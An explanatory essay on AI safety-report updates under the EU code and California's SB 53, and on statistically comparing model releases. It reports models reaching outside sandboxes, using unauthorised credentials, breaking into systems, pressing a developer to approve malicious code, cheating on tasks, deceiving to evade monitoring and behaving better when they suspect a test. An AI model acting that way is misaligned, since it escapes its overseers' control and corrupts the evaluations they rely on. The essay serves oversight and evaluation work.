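A limit on model drift would require a report whenever a model had changed enough, regardless of the date. The European Union and California have similar rules, though neither uses a fixed measure of drift. The lab itself first decides whether a change is large enough to report, so it can end up filing two new reports in half a year or none. The EU also requires an update at least every six months for a lab's most capable models, with some exemptions.

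### What the European code requires

Labs can choose to follow the European code of practice to meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The relevant part, the *Safety & Security Chapter* (available in full from the Future of Life Institute), applies to models that could cause large-scale harm, for example by helping people make biological weapons or by escaping human control. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

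Before a lab puts such a model on the European market, it must assess the risks in full and give the EU's AI Office a Model Report. In the report, the lab must explain why it considers the risks acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would fail. The lab therefore sets some of the conditions for an update in advance. For instance, if a lab argued that its model was safe because the model could not break into a well-defended network, it would have to update the report if the model did so in a later test.

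Measure 7.6 of the code covers updates. A lab must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its explanation. The code gives five examples:

- One of the conditions that the lab listed in advance has come true.
- The model's abilities, tendencies or access have changed materially, for example through retraining, new tools or more computing power for each answer.
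- People are using the model, or building it into products, in materially different ways.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New evidence, such as a much better way of testing, suggests that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

The lab may therefore have to update its Model Report even if it has changed nothing. For example, if outside researchers found a way to get far more hacking ability out of a model, the report could immediately be out of date.

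After an event like this, the lab has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish the update, but the code doesn't specify how many days. The rule for deliberate changes is much stricter. The lab must complete a new risk assessment and update the report before a material change to the model reaches the market. It can reuse any parts of the old assessment that still apply.

A lab can't avoid these rules by renaming its model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes European Commission guidelines that treat everything a lab develops from one large pre-training run, the first and biggest stage of training, as the same model. Under these guidelines, a lab that retrains its model every month and renames it each time is still updating one model.

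### The six-month minimum and its exemptions

A lab must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market, unless one of three exemptions applies.

A lab is exempt if the model's abilities, tendencies and access have not changed since the last report. The exemption omits the word "materially", so even a small change could rule it out, and a lab that retrains its model every month could hardly use it.

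A company is also exempt from updating its report if it will put a more capable model on the market in less than a month. The AI Office loses little, because the new model needs its own report. But launches can be delayed, and OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The code sets no new date for the overdue update if the launch is delayed or cancelled.

The last exemption is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must have had a full assessment or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. For each risk, the lab must not foresee any materially different way for harm to occur. The model must also score no higher than the reference on quick tests of ability, and the lab must not know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk. A lab can use a rival's model as the reference only if it knows enough about that model's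 design, abilities and safeguards. This is stricter than G42's policy of relying on a rival's published results.

The lab may ignore minor increases in ability that don't materially increase the risk. If each version became the reference for the next, these increases could add up to a large one. The code does not expressly forbid this, although a lab that noticed the total increase would have a reason to stop relying on the exemption.

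### Lighter tests, delivery dates and incidents

Between full assessments, a lab must run lighter tests, which can be automatic, at trigger points it chooses and justifies in its safety framework. These can depend on time, computing power, stage of development or who has access. METR's example framework suggests testing after every doubling of effective compute and every round of later training, and before giving a model new tools or letting more teams use it. Real frameworks can be vaguer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote for both the European code and California's law, provides only that OpenAI "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for example when it releases an updated model.

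The lab must give the AI Office an updated report within five business days of approving it. It can take up to 15 business days longer with a new or updated report if the AI Office thinks the lab is acting in good faith and the lab immediately provides a shorter interim report. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable. This is close to the compromise of publishing the main results on launch day and the details within a month, except that the lab must finish its assessment before launch and only the AI Office is guaranteed to see the reports.

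Serious incidents have much shorter deadlines, which start when the lab learns that its model was involved or has good reason to suspect it:

| What the model led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

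The lab must then send the AI Office updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The code sets no separate deadline for reporting near misses, which it defines as situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't.

The public sees much less than the AI Office. A lab must publish a summary of its Model Report, and of each update, only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. It can leave out commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

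### What California requires

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires labs to report more directly to the public. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the European threshold. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text.

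California's law requires a lab to publish a transparency report by the day it makes a new model, or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, available to others. A large lab must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, so a report on ChatGPT's April 2025 update would probably not have had to mention the model's flattery.

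The law does not define "substantially modified" but requires each large lab to describe in its published safety framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to report. This lets every lab set its own standard, although the legislature declared in the same law that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". OpenAI's framework explains when the company will update its European Model Report but contains no test for a substantial modification under California's law.

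Deploying a model internally does not require a public report. But a large lab must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models. It must do this every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses and gives the office in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

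Labs must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the law's four kinds of critical incident require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

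Earlier versions of the rules were stricter. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, amendments changed the definition of a critical incident so that some kinds count only if they result in harm. SB 1047, a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required labs to report incidents within 72 hours and undergo independent audits every year, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

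New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, also sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Congress had passed no comparable federal law by early December 2026. One of the main bills before it, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require labs to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so releases would determine when the requirement applies.

### One model, six months and two sets of rules

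Suppose a large lab launches its most capable model in Europe and California on 1 January and makes a small update on the first of each month. On 1 March the lab also doubles the time the model spends thinking before it answers. On 10 May the model is working on a customer's coding task when it tries to log in to a power company's control system. The login fails and nobody is harmed.

| Date | Due in Europe | Due in California | What the public sees |
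|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January: launch | Full assessment and Model Report, to the AI Office | Transparency report | California's report and perhaps a summary of the European one |
| 1 February: small update | Lighter tests, if the lab's triggers require them | Nothing, unless the lab calls the update substantial | Probably nothing |
| 1 March: doubled thinking time | New assessment and updated report, if the change is material | New transparency report, if the change is substantial | Depends on the lab's decision |
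| 1 April | Nothing | Summary of internal-use risk, to the Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
| 10 May: near miss | Updated report within a reasonable time, if the near miss undermines the last one | Usually nothing | Probably nothing |
| 1 July | Updated report, if the lab has sent none since January | Second summary of internal-use risk | Perhaps a European summary |

The increase in thinking time matches one of the code's examples, more computing power for each answer. But the code requires an update only if the increase materially changes the model. If the lab decides that it does, it must finish the new assessment before 1 March, which means starting around the time of its February update if testing takes four weeks. If the lab decides that the change isn't material, it can switch on the extra thinking time without telling the AI Office.

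The lab's duties in May depend on how far the model's attack got. If the login had succeeded and led to a serious cybersecurity breach, the lab would have had to report it to the AI Office by 15 May. If the model had then done serious and irreversible damage to the power supply, the deadline would have been 12 May. Because the login failed, the lab only has to consider whether its January explanation still holds. That explanation no longer holds if it relied on the model never attacking real systems.

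California would normally require no incident report, because nobody was harmed. If the model had also hidden its attempt from the lab's monitoring, this might have counted as the fourth kind of incident. If the lab had discovered it the same day, it would have had until 25 May to report it. The report would have gone to the Office of Emergency Services, not to the public.

A lab that considered both events important would send the AI Office two updated reports before July and publish a second transparency report in California. A lab that considered neither important would send the AI Office nothing until 1 July and might publish nothing before then. If it planned to launch a more capable model later in July, it could skip the July update.

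### The case for letting labs decide

The main argument for this flexibility is that most changes don't matter much. If every monthly update needed a full evaluation, testers would have almost no time to design better tests, which was the problem Anthropic had with its three-month rounds. And if most of the monthly reports contained nothing important, readers might stop paying attention and miss one that did.

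A precise definition could also miss the changes that matter. A law that required a report after a 10 percent increase in training compute would encourage labs to stop at 9 percent. It would also miss new tools, longer thinking time and edits to a model's standing instructions.

Anthropic argues for flexible, lightweight standards that can change as labs agree on better practices, though it also wants labs to update their system cards when they substantially modify a model. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, makes a similar case. It favours starting with compulsory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

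### The case against

A lab pays for each report but bears little of the harm from a missing one, so it gains from deciding that a change is immaterial. Suppose a report costs 1 unit, and failing to report a change that matters does 20 units of harm. A lab that cared about all of this harm would report any change with more than a 5 percent chance of mattering, while a lab that bore only a quarter of it would report only changes with more than a 20 percent chance. The second lab could do this without lying, by judging doubtful changes to be immaterial.

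Even a lab that wants to report properly may misjudge whether a change is material, because it often can't tell until it has tested the model. OpenAI thought its April 2025 update to GPT-4o was fairly subtle, and its test results supported this. Lighter tests help only if they measure the right thing and are large enough. Suppose an update lowers the share of jailbreaks that a model withstands from 90 to 85 percent. If the lab tries 100 jailbreaks on each version, it has only about a one-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant drop. With 1,000 on each, the chance is about nine in ten.

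A lab that compares each version only with the previous one may also never find a substantial modification, even if the small changes add up to a large one. Europe's six-month minimum should catch this, because the lab has to consider everything that has changed since its last report. California has no such minimum for public reports.

Labs have written looser versions of some European rules into their own frameworks. The code requires an update every six months unless an exemption applies. OpenAI promises to decide every six months whether to update, and it won't consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". Unlike the code's exemption, this wording includes "materially" and leaves out the model's tendencies and access to tools. A model that had become less honest without becoming more capable could qualify for OpenAI's exemption but not for the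 code's.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) promises a full risk assessment of its models at least once a year, half as often as the code's minimum for the most capable ones. xAI also requires evaluations before each public release, so it may do more in practice. More generally, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that labs' updated frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear rules about who decides. Without a numerical threshold, it is hard to show that a lab has misjudged a change.

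### How outsiders could check the lab's judgement

The AI Office has some means of checking, because labs must record the key decisions in their risk assessments and provide the record on request. The office could ask a lab for every update made since January, with its reasons for treating each as immaterial, and then have a few of them tested. The lab would not have to write more reports, but it would know that the office might examine the changes it had not reported.

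Outside evaluators can also challenge a lab's judgement. The code requires each lab to give a suitable number of them free access to its most capable models after release, including versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe or safer" exemption applies. The lab normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. If evaluators found that longer thinking time had made a model much better at hacking, the lab would have reasonable grounds to update its report, whatever it had decided in March.

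California's officials have fewer ways to check whether labs comply. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. It expects enforcement to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions. Outsiders may not know that a lab has modified a model. Singapore's financial reporting rules avoid some of this problem because auditors identify most of the warning signs that require a company to publish quarterly accounts.

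Clearer triggers for reporting would help under both the European code and California's law. A lab could commit in advance to treating certain changes as material, such as any new ability to act unattended or a doubling of thinking time, and use its own judgement for the rest. Regulators could then check the listed changes easily, and the lab would still have to report other important ones.

### Enforcement by December 2026

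The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Labs send their Model Reports to the AI Office in confidence, so outsiders can't count the updates to these reports or compare them with the changes labs have made to their models.

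California's penalties are much smaller. Large labs face fines of up to $1 million per violation, and the attorney general enforces the law, according to the law firm O'Melveny. If holding back an update for four weeks of testing would cost a lab $10 million in sales, a $1 million fine would not make it wait, though the damage to its reputation might matter more.

The first prominent complaint concerned new models rather than modified ones. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI may have broken California's law with its latest releases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. OpenAI's framework describes most of its risk levels for loss of control as exploratory, which may make it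 harder to establish exactly what the company promised.

The rules for incidents have already proved too narrow. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 had not applied to the OpenAI hack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake. A break-in that injures nobody and causes no catastrophe usually falls outside California's definition, while the European code covers any serious cybersecurity breach. Under both sets of rules, the deadline starts only when the lab learns of the incident. Anthropic discovered in August 2026 that one of its models had broken into another organisation's systems in January, so even a five-day deadline could have produced a report seven months after the break-in.

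*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a review of SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, supports the law's combination of flexibility for labs and checks by government. But Ziosi and her co-authors conclude that California needs a stronger capacity to evaluate models and must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so weaknesses in California's rules could spread.

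From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce yearly reports that combine and anonymise the details of critical incidents. By the same date, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The law does not require the department to define "substantially modified".

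## Comparing one release with the next: repeated tests and shared test sets

To decide whether a change is material, a lab or a regulator has to compare the new version of a model with an old one. Comparing scores from two system cards is often unreliable, because the lab may have changed its tests in between. Labs can avoid much of this problem by running both versions through the same test. But successive versions may differ too little for a test of ordinary size to detect, and the differences shrink as reports become more frequent. Newer models are also more likely to treat a prompt as a possible test, which can make them look safer than they are.

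### One test, three models

Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives results for several models on the same test. The test puts a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks the model can reach. It had more than 1,800 scenarios (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*). Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 percent and Mythos 5 in 39 percent (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

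Companies do something similar when they change an accounting method. Suppose a software company used to count a yearly subscription as income on the day of sale and now spreads it over twelve months. Its new figures will look worse than last year's even if business is the same, so it restates last year's figures (recalculates them by the new method) and prints both years side by side.

Restating a safety result is harder than restating a company's accounts, because the company needs only its old records, while a lab has to run the old model again. The lab must have kept that model and must decide which tools and instructions to give it. If Anthropic ran Mythos 5 with November's tools, it could compare the two models fairly, but the result wouldn't show how Mythos 5 behaved for its users in June.

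The lab also has to decide what to count. Later in November, Anthropic published results from another sandbox test, Siren. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) explains that the test gives models routine tasks and places something outside the sandbox that would help to finish them. According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), Siren counts three things separately: whether a model tries to reach outside, whether it uses what it finds, and whether it does so without any reasonable claim to permission.

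Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models reached outside in 21 to 32 percent of Siren's scenarios, but they used something without permission in only 0.6 to 1.6 percent. Given these results and the system card's test, Anthropic could truthfully have reported Mythos 5.2's rate as about 1 percent, 3 percent or more than 20 percent. A lab that switched between these measures from one report to the next could make its results appear much better, or hide a large improvement.

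The choice of older models matters too. On Siren's strictest measure, Mythos 5 scored 25.8 percent and Mythos 5.1 scored 12.7 percent. A reader who saw only the results for Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 might think Anthropic had suddenly solved the problem, while all three results suggest it made progress in at least two steps. A lab could also make a new model look better by comparing it only with an unusually bad old one. Including the version users are about to give up would prevent this.

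### How large a test has to be

The gap between 39 and 3.1 percent is far too large to be chance, but the gap between 3.3 and 3.1 percent is about four scenarios in 1,800. Statisticians usually want a test to meet two standards. If the models are really the same, it should wrongly find a difference no more than 5 percent of the time (the significance level). If they really differ by the stated amount, it should find the difference at least 80 percent of the time (the power). For true rates *p* and *q*, the number of independent scenarios that each model needs is roughly:

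7.85 × (*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*))/(*p* − *q*)²

The difference between the rates is squared, so halving it makes the test about four times as large.

| Rates to tell apart | Scenarios needed per model |
|---|---|
| 3.1% and 39% | about 20 |
| 3.1% and 10% | about 200 |
| 3.1% and 5.1% | about 1,500 |
| 3.1% and 4.1% | about 5,400 |
| 3.1% and 3.3% | more than 121,000 |

Anthropic's test was therefore large enough to distinguish Mythos 5.2 from Sonnet 5.5, which scored 5.1 percent, but far too small to rank Mythos 5.2 against Opus 5.5. The results are consistent with Mythos 5.2 being anywhere from 1.4 points better than Opus 5.5 to 1 point worse. That range is more useful than the ranking because it rules out Mythos 5.2 being much worse than Opus 5.5.

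Testing both models on the same scenarios can reduce the number needed, because a hard scenario is then hard for both. If the two models behaved differently in only 1 percent of scenarios, detecting a difference of 0.2 points would still take about 20,000 scenarios, eleven times as many as Anthropic used.

A test needs even more scenarios when they resemble one another. Siren has about 1,700 scenarios but only 26 weakened sandboxes, or about 65 scenarios per sandbox. A model that finds a way out of one sandbox will probably find it again in many of the other scenarios that use that sandbox. If results from the same sandbox have a correlation of just 0.05, 1,700 scenarios give about as much information on a model's overall rate as 400 independent ones. A lab that wants a more precise result should build more kinds of sandbox instead of adding tasks to the same ones.

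Differences in ability can be easier to detect. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software flaws, compared with 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5. About 280 flaws would have been enough to detect a gap of that size.

Tests with human participants are much smaller, and labs can't easily repeat them with an older model. The Mythos 5.2 card describes an exercise in which experts used the model to work on difficult biology and chemistry problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that graders estimated it would take 15 working days to reproduce the experts' work without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from 54 to 96 percent. Anthropic also can't simply give the same experts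 the older model and the same problem, because they have already solved it.

### False alarms and slow drift

Suppose a lab compares each new version with the last one on a single test, and nothing has really changed. At the usual 5 percent significance level, each report has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. If the alarms are independent, a lab that reports four times a year has a 19 percent chance of at least one in a year (1 − 0.95⁴). A lab that reports every month has a 46 percent chance.

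Most reports contain many scores, which makes the problem worse. With 20 independent scores, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports mixed results. In long conversations, the model did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. It also scored slightly lower on election integrity, but Anthropic noted that this difference was within the margin of error. Without that note, a journalist could easily have reported it as a decline.

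A lab that reports monthly can keep its yearly chance of a false alarm at 5 percent by using a stricter significance level of about 0.4 percent for each report. It would then need about 74 percent more scenarios per report to keep the same power. If it instead divided a fixed yearly number of scenarios among more reports, it would miss more real changes.

Slow changes are harder to detect. Suppose a model's rate of misbehaviour rises by 0.2 percentage points a month, from 3.1 percent to 5.5 percent over a year. The lab would need more than 121,000 scenarios per version to detect a one-month rise, and about 14,000 to detect a three-month rise. But if it compared the first version with the one a year later, it would have about a 94 percent chance of detecting the rise with only 1,800 scenarios per version.

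Twelve monthly reports in a row could therefore each contain a reassuring comparison while the model became much worse over the year. A lab that has kept its old versions can prevent this with little extra work by comparing each new version with last month's and with one from a year earlier. Companies already compare each quarter with the same quarter of the previous year, though mainly to allow for seasonal changes in sales.

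Frequent reports help detect a sudden change that lasts. If each test has a 50 percent chance of detecting the change, there is a 94 percent chance that at least one of four tests will, provided that each uses new scenarios and compares the model with a version from before the change. Readers then have to look at the whole series instead of reacting to each result, and a lab could say in advance how many poor results in a row would make it investigate.

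### What breaks a series

A test stops being useful for comparing models when they all score nearly perfectly. OpenAI retired its two old prompt injection tests for this reason. If a model never misbehaves in 1,800 independent scenarios, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as 0.17 percent. Two models with perfect scores could differ greatly within that range, and the difference would matter for a model that handles millions of tasks a day. A lab that replaces a test with a harder one can keep the series going by running the last few models on the new test.

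Small changes to instructions can matter more than a new model. When Anthropic named the type of sandbox and listed six rules in the standing instructions, models became 68 to 96 percent less likely to reach outside the sandbox, according to Faisal. A model that had done so in 30 percent of scenarios would then do so in 1 to 10 percent, without retraining. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most 6 percentage points. But in five of the six models, the rate fell by 23 to 26 points when Anthropic removed wording that gave them broad authority or told them to search thoroughly.

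If Anthropic puts the six rules into its products, users will be safer, and a test that includes the rules will reflect the products more accurately. But its results would not be directly comparable with those of earlier tests that left the rules out. Anthropic could test the new model once with the rules and once without them, report both results, and include the rules in later tests.

Tools can have a similar effect. Giving models a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox reduced how often they reached outside it by 7 to 33 points. Anthropic's automated audit uses one AI model to probe another for bad behaviour. According to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of Claude Mythos Preview's model card, the audit added real computer tools with that release. A model with real tools has more ways to misbehave than one that can only describe what it would do, so more bad behaviour in the new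 audit doesn't necessarily mean the model is worse.

Sometimes a measure changes but its name doesn't. Anthropic renamed its version of a public index of AI capability the day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, so that readers would not confuse its figures with the public leaderboard's. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it corrected the reported effort setting at which Fable 5 had done best on one test, from "max" to "high". Anyone who later repeated the test at the wrong setting might have mistaken the effect of the setting for a difference between models. Dated corrections like these let readers correct a series of results, which they can't do if a lab replaces the old figure without a note.

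### With and without safeguards

A lab can test a model as users get it, with filters and refusals, or with those safeguards turned off. The two tests measure different things, so a series that mixes them can't show how the model has changed between releases. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, proposes that labs publish both results. It points out that a model may look safe only because it isn't capable enough to do harm. Its safeguards could then fail when a more capable version arrives. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still be very dangerous if someone gets round the refusals or steals the weights.

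Bowen and colleagues tested four models that were already public on their knowledge of chemistry that could be misused, then measured how often each complied with dangerous requests on the same subject. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o had about the same knowledge, answering 70 to 75 percent of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15 percent. A report on knowledge alone would have put the two models in the same class. The models are old now. The researchers also had no versions without safeguards, so they had to use questions harmless enough to pass the filters.

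Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but Fable has stronger safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). When Fable's filters block a cybersecurity request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. A test of Fable's hacking ability through the ordinary product would therefore partly test Opus 4.8. If Anthropic later switched to a newer substitute, the score could rise even though Fable itself had not changed.

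The filters also change from one version to the next. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 percent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic said its safeguards were just as robust. Both could be true if the old filters had blocked many harmless requests. To check this, a reader would need results for both harmless and harmful requests, before and after the change.

The proposal doesn't fully solve one difficulty with reporting both kinds of result. Labs build some caution into a model during training, so they can't simply switch it all off. They often test a version trained to refuse less, and Bowen and colleagues complain that Anthropic had not clearly defined its "low-refusal" versions. If a lab changed how it made such versions, their results would no longer be comparable with earlier ones, even if the public model stayed the same.

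### When models suspect a test

Comparisons also fail if a new model recognises the test more often than the old one did. The UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of how it tends to behave) in 96 percent of cases. A model may consider this possibility without believing it, and may behave the same either way. But when a model considers it in nearly every case, the test gives little evidence of how the model behaves when it thinks the situation is real.

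A model's test results can improve from one release to the next with no improvement for users if each version suspects more often that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test 35 percent of the time, it will misbehave in 6.5 percent of test cases. If the next version suspects a test 43 percent of the time and is otherwise identical, that rate will fall to 5.7 percent. If a later version suspects a test 96 percent of the time, the rate will be 0.4 percent.

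The two lower figures come from Anthropic's own audits. Its researchers examine a model's internal activity for signs that it treats a situation as a test and lets this affect a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that they found such signs in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little information on whether suspicion of being tested makes Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the series for the effect of suspicion. Anthropic had already listed suspicion as a limitation in its August Risk Report, where it wrote that suspicion may be more common than the company believes.

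In a test by the institute, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, and newer Claude models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree on whether the newer ones improved because of better training or because they knew about the test. The fall from 39 to 3.1 percent in the sandbox test could also have either cause. 杨 reports that Anthropic thinks its training on boundaries may have helped on Siren but has not fully established the cause.

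Labs could reduce the doubt by running each scenario in a more realistic and a less realistic version. If a model behaves equally well in both, its suspicion that it is being tested probably explains little of its score. Labs could also publish, beside every result, the share of cases in which the model suspected a test, so readers would at least know when two scores came from very different conditions. Records of real use are even better evidence, but users' requests change from month to month, so these records don't allow clean comparisons over time either.

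### Gray Swan's tracker and METR's tasks

A lab that restates its own results helps readers compare its models with each other, but comparing them with rivals' models requires someone to run the same test on all of them. In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, whose measures include how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
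|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The gap between the top three models and the bottom two is large enough to trust for these scenarios, but the order of the top three is less certain. If Gray Swan runs each scenario equally often, a model that cheats in only one of the 25 scenarios will score 4 percent if it cheats in every run of that scenario and 0.8 percent if it cheats in a fifth of them. Astra's lead over Fable could therefore depend on a single scenario, and more runs of the same 25 would not settle the order. Results for each scenario would show whether a model cheats occasionally in all of them or always in one.

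METR has a different problem, because its tasks keep becoming too easy for new models. To measure a model's time horizon, it needs tasks that the model completes about half the time. In March 2025 the best models could do tasks that take a person about an hour, so METR needed few long ones. In January 2026 it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours, and recalculated older models' results on the new set. By November public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, measured on another group of new, harder tasks.

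METR can change its tasks and still continue the series because it measures all of them in the same unit, the time a skilled person needs. A new ten-hour task can be compared directly with an old one. Gray Swan's percentages have no such unit. If it replaced five easy scenarios with five hard ones, every model's rate could rise, and it would have to retest the old models to measure the increase.

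But METR's unit is expensive to use. To time three people on each of 20 tasks that take 27 hours, METR would have to pay for 1,620 hours of skilled work. If it relies on estimates instead, their errors will distort the part of the scale where the newest models fall. Comparing individual models also becomes harder. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but it relied mainly on one programming task and on what Anthropic told it. It had formed this view by 23 September, using an early version of the model, and published it 47 days later.

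### Keeping part of the test the same

Using the same test for every release makes comparison easy, but labs can train their models for it, on purpose or by accident, and the test may no longer cover the dangers that matter. Writing a new test for every report avoids these problems, but readers then can't tell whether a higher score came from a safer model or easier questions.

Exam boards face the same choice and often repeat some questions from one year to the next. A lab or an outside evaluator could similarly keep a small core of tests fixed and change the rest for each report. The fixed tests allow comparison between reports, and the new ones can cover new kinds of attack.

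If the core is too small, the lab may miss real changes between versions. Suppose a test has 400 jailbreaks, 100 of them in the core, and a model withstands about 90 percent. The lab could reliably detect a change of only about 12 points using the core alone, or about 6 points using all 400. It can compare the versions on all 400 by running the new jailbreaks on the previous version too. The lab would then also be restating its last result on the current test.

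Running both versions on both parts also helps reveal tuning. Suppose the new version withstands 95 percent of the core jailbreaks, up from 80 percent, while both versions withstand 80 percent of the new ones. The lab has probably taught the model to refuse the core jailbreaks without making it safer in general. If the score rises equally on both parts, the improvement is more likely to be real, unless the lab picked the best of several versions.

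It would be better for an outside body to keep the core questions than for the lab to do so, because a lab could hardly avoid training against questions its own staff had studied. The questions would still become less secret over time, because they pass through the lab's servers whenever anyone tests a model there. The outside body could replace a quarter of the core questions each year, leaving three-quarters in common with the year before. After four years none of the original questions would remain, so a comparison over that period would depend on a chain of comparisons over shorter periods.

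Such chains can mislead because two tests of similar behaviour can both show that a model has improved but give different sizes for the improvement. On the system card's test, the rate for Mythos 5.2 was about a thirteenth of that for Mythos 5, while on Siren's strictest measure it was at most a sixteenth. Each added comparison therefore introduces some error. If a few old models were kept available, comparing them directly with new ones every year or two would show how much error had built up.

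Proposed reporting standards would make breaks in a series of results easier to notice. Under STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues proposed in August 2025 for chemical and biological tests, labs would explain how they built and graded a test, how they brought out the model's best performance and how people did on the same questions. Bowen and colleagues would add results with and without safeguards, including how well the safeguards hold up against attack. A November 2026 proposal by cheema would add the effect of a model suspecting that it is being tested. If two successive reports included all of this, a reader could see what had changed in the test, but would still need the old model's score on the new test to know how much the change mattered.
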